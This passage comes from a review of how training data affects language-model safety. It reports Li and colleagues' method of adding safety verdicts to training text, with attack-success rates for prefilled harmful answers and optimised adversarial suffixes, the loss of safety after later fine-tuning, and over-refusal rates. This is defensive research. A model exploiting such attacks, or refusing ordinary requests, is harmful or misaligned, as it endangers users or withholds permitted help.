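Li and colleagues instead teach the model to check its own text as it writes. They split the pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier judge each one. They added the verdict after each segment, so a paragraph about baking is followed by "Safe", and a violent threat is followed by "Unsafe", the type of harm and a signal to stop. The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the ordinary text. They added the same kind of verdicts to the fine-tuning data, which came from Tülu 3's collection and included harmful prompts with refusals.

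They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with the verdicts included in one training stage, both stages, or neither. The figures below show the share of attacks that got a harmful reply.

| Verdicts included in | Start of a harmful answer supplied | Machine-optimised text added to AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
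| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Verdicts in pretraining alone were useless, apparently because the model stopped producing them after fine-tuning taught it a different format. With verdicts in both stages, the model recognised 91.2% of harmful replies, compared with 80.4% with verdicts only in fine-tuning. This is good evidence that training data can improve a model's recognition of harm, as the knowledge account holds. But these data label harm explicitly, unlike ordinary pairs of prompts and refusals. The advantage also shrank in larger models, which may already have learned more about harm from ordinary text.

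Both methods have problems. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal in their *Safety Pretraining* model, but Li and colleagues report that it gave helpful replies to 88.7% of ordinary instructions, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for their own. The resistance of Li and colleagues' model to later fine-tuning depends on the developer controlling that fine-tuning, because the developer has to mix some of the original fine-tuning examples into any new training data and add a cue that makes the model start with a verdict. Without these measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

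### What developers disclose

Companies publish much more about their methods than about their data. OpenAI's description of o1's training data mentions public text, text from commercial partners and filters for personal or harmful content. The system card says o1 "inherits" earlier training in refusing harmful requests. Its account of the training doesn't include the number of safety examples, the share of refusals or results for a version trained without safety examples. *Tulu 3* reports that, in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on a popular public ranking had publicly available post-training data.

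A published policy or constitution helps outsiders judge what a company wants its model to do, but it doesn't show how many examples the company made from the document or how much of the model's safety came from harmful prompts. To measure that contribution, a developer would have to train models that differ only in their safety data, as OpenAI did when it compared refusals with safe completions.
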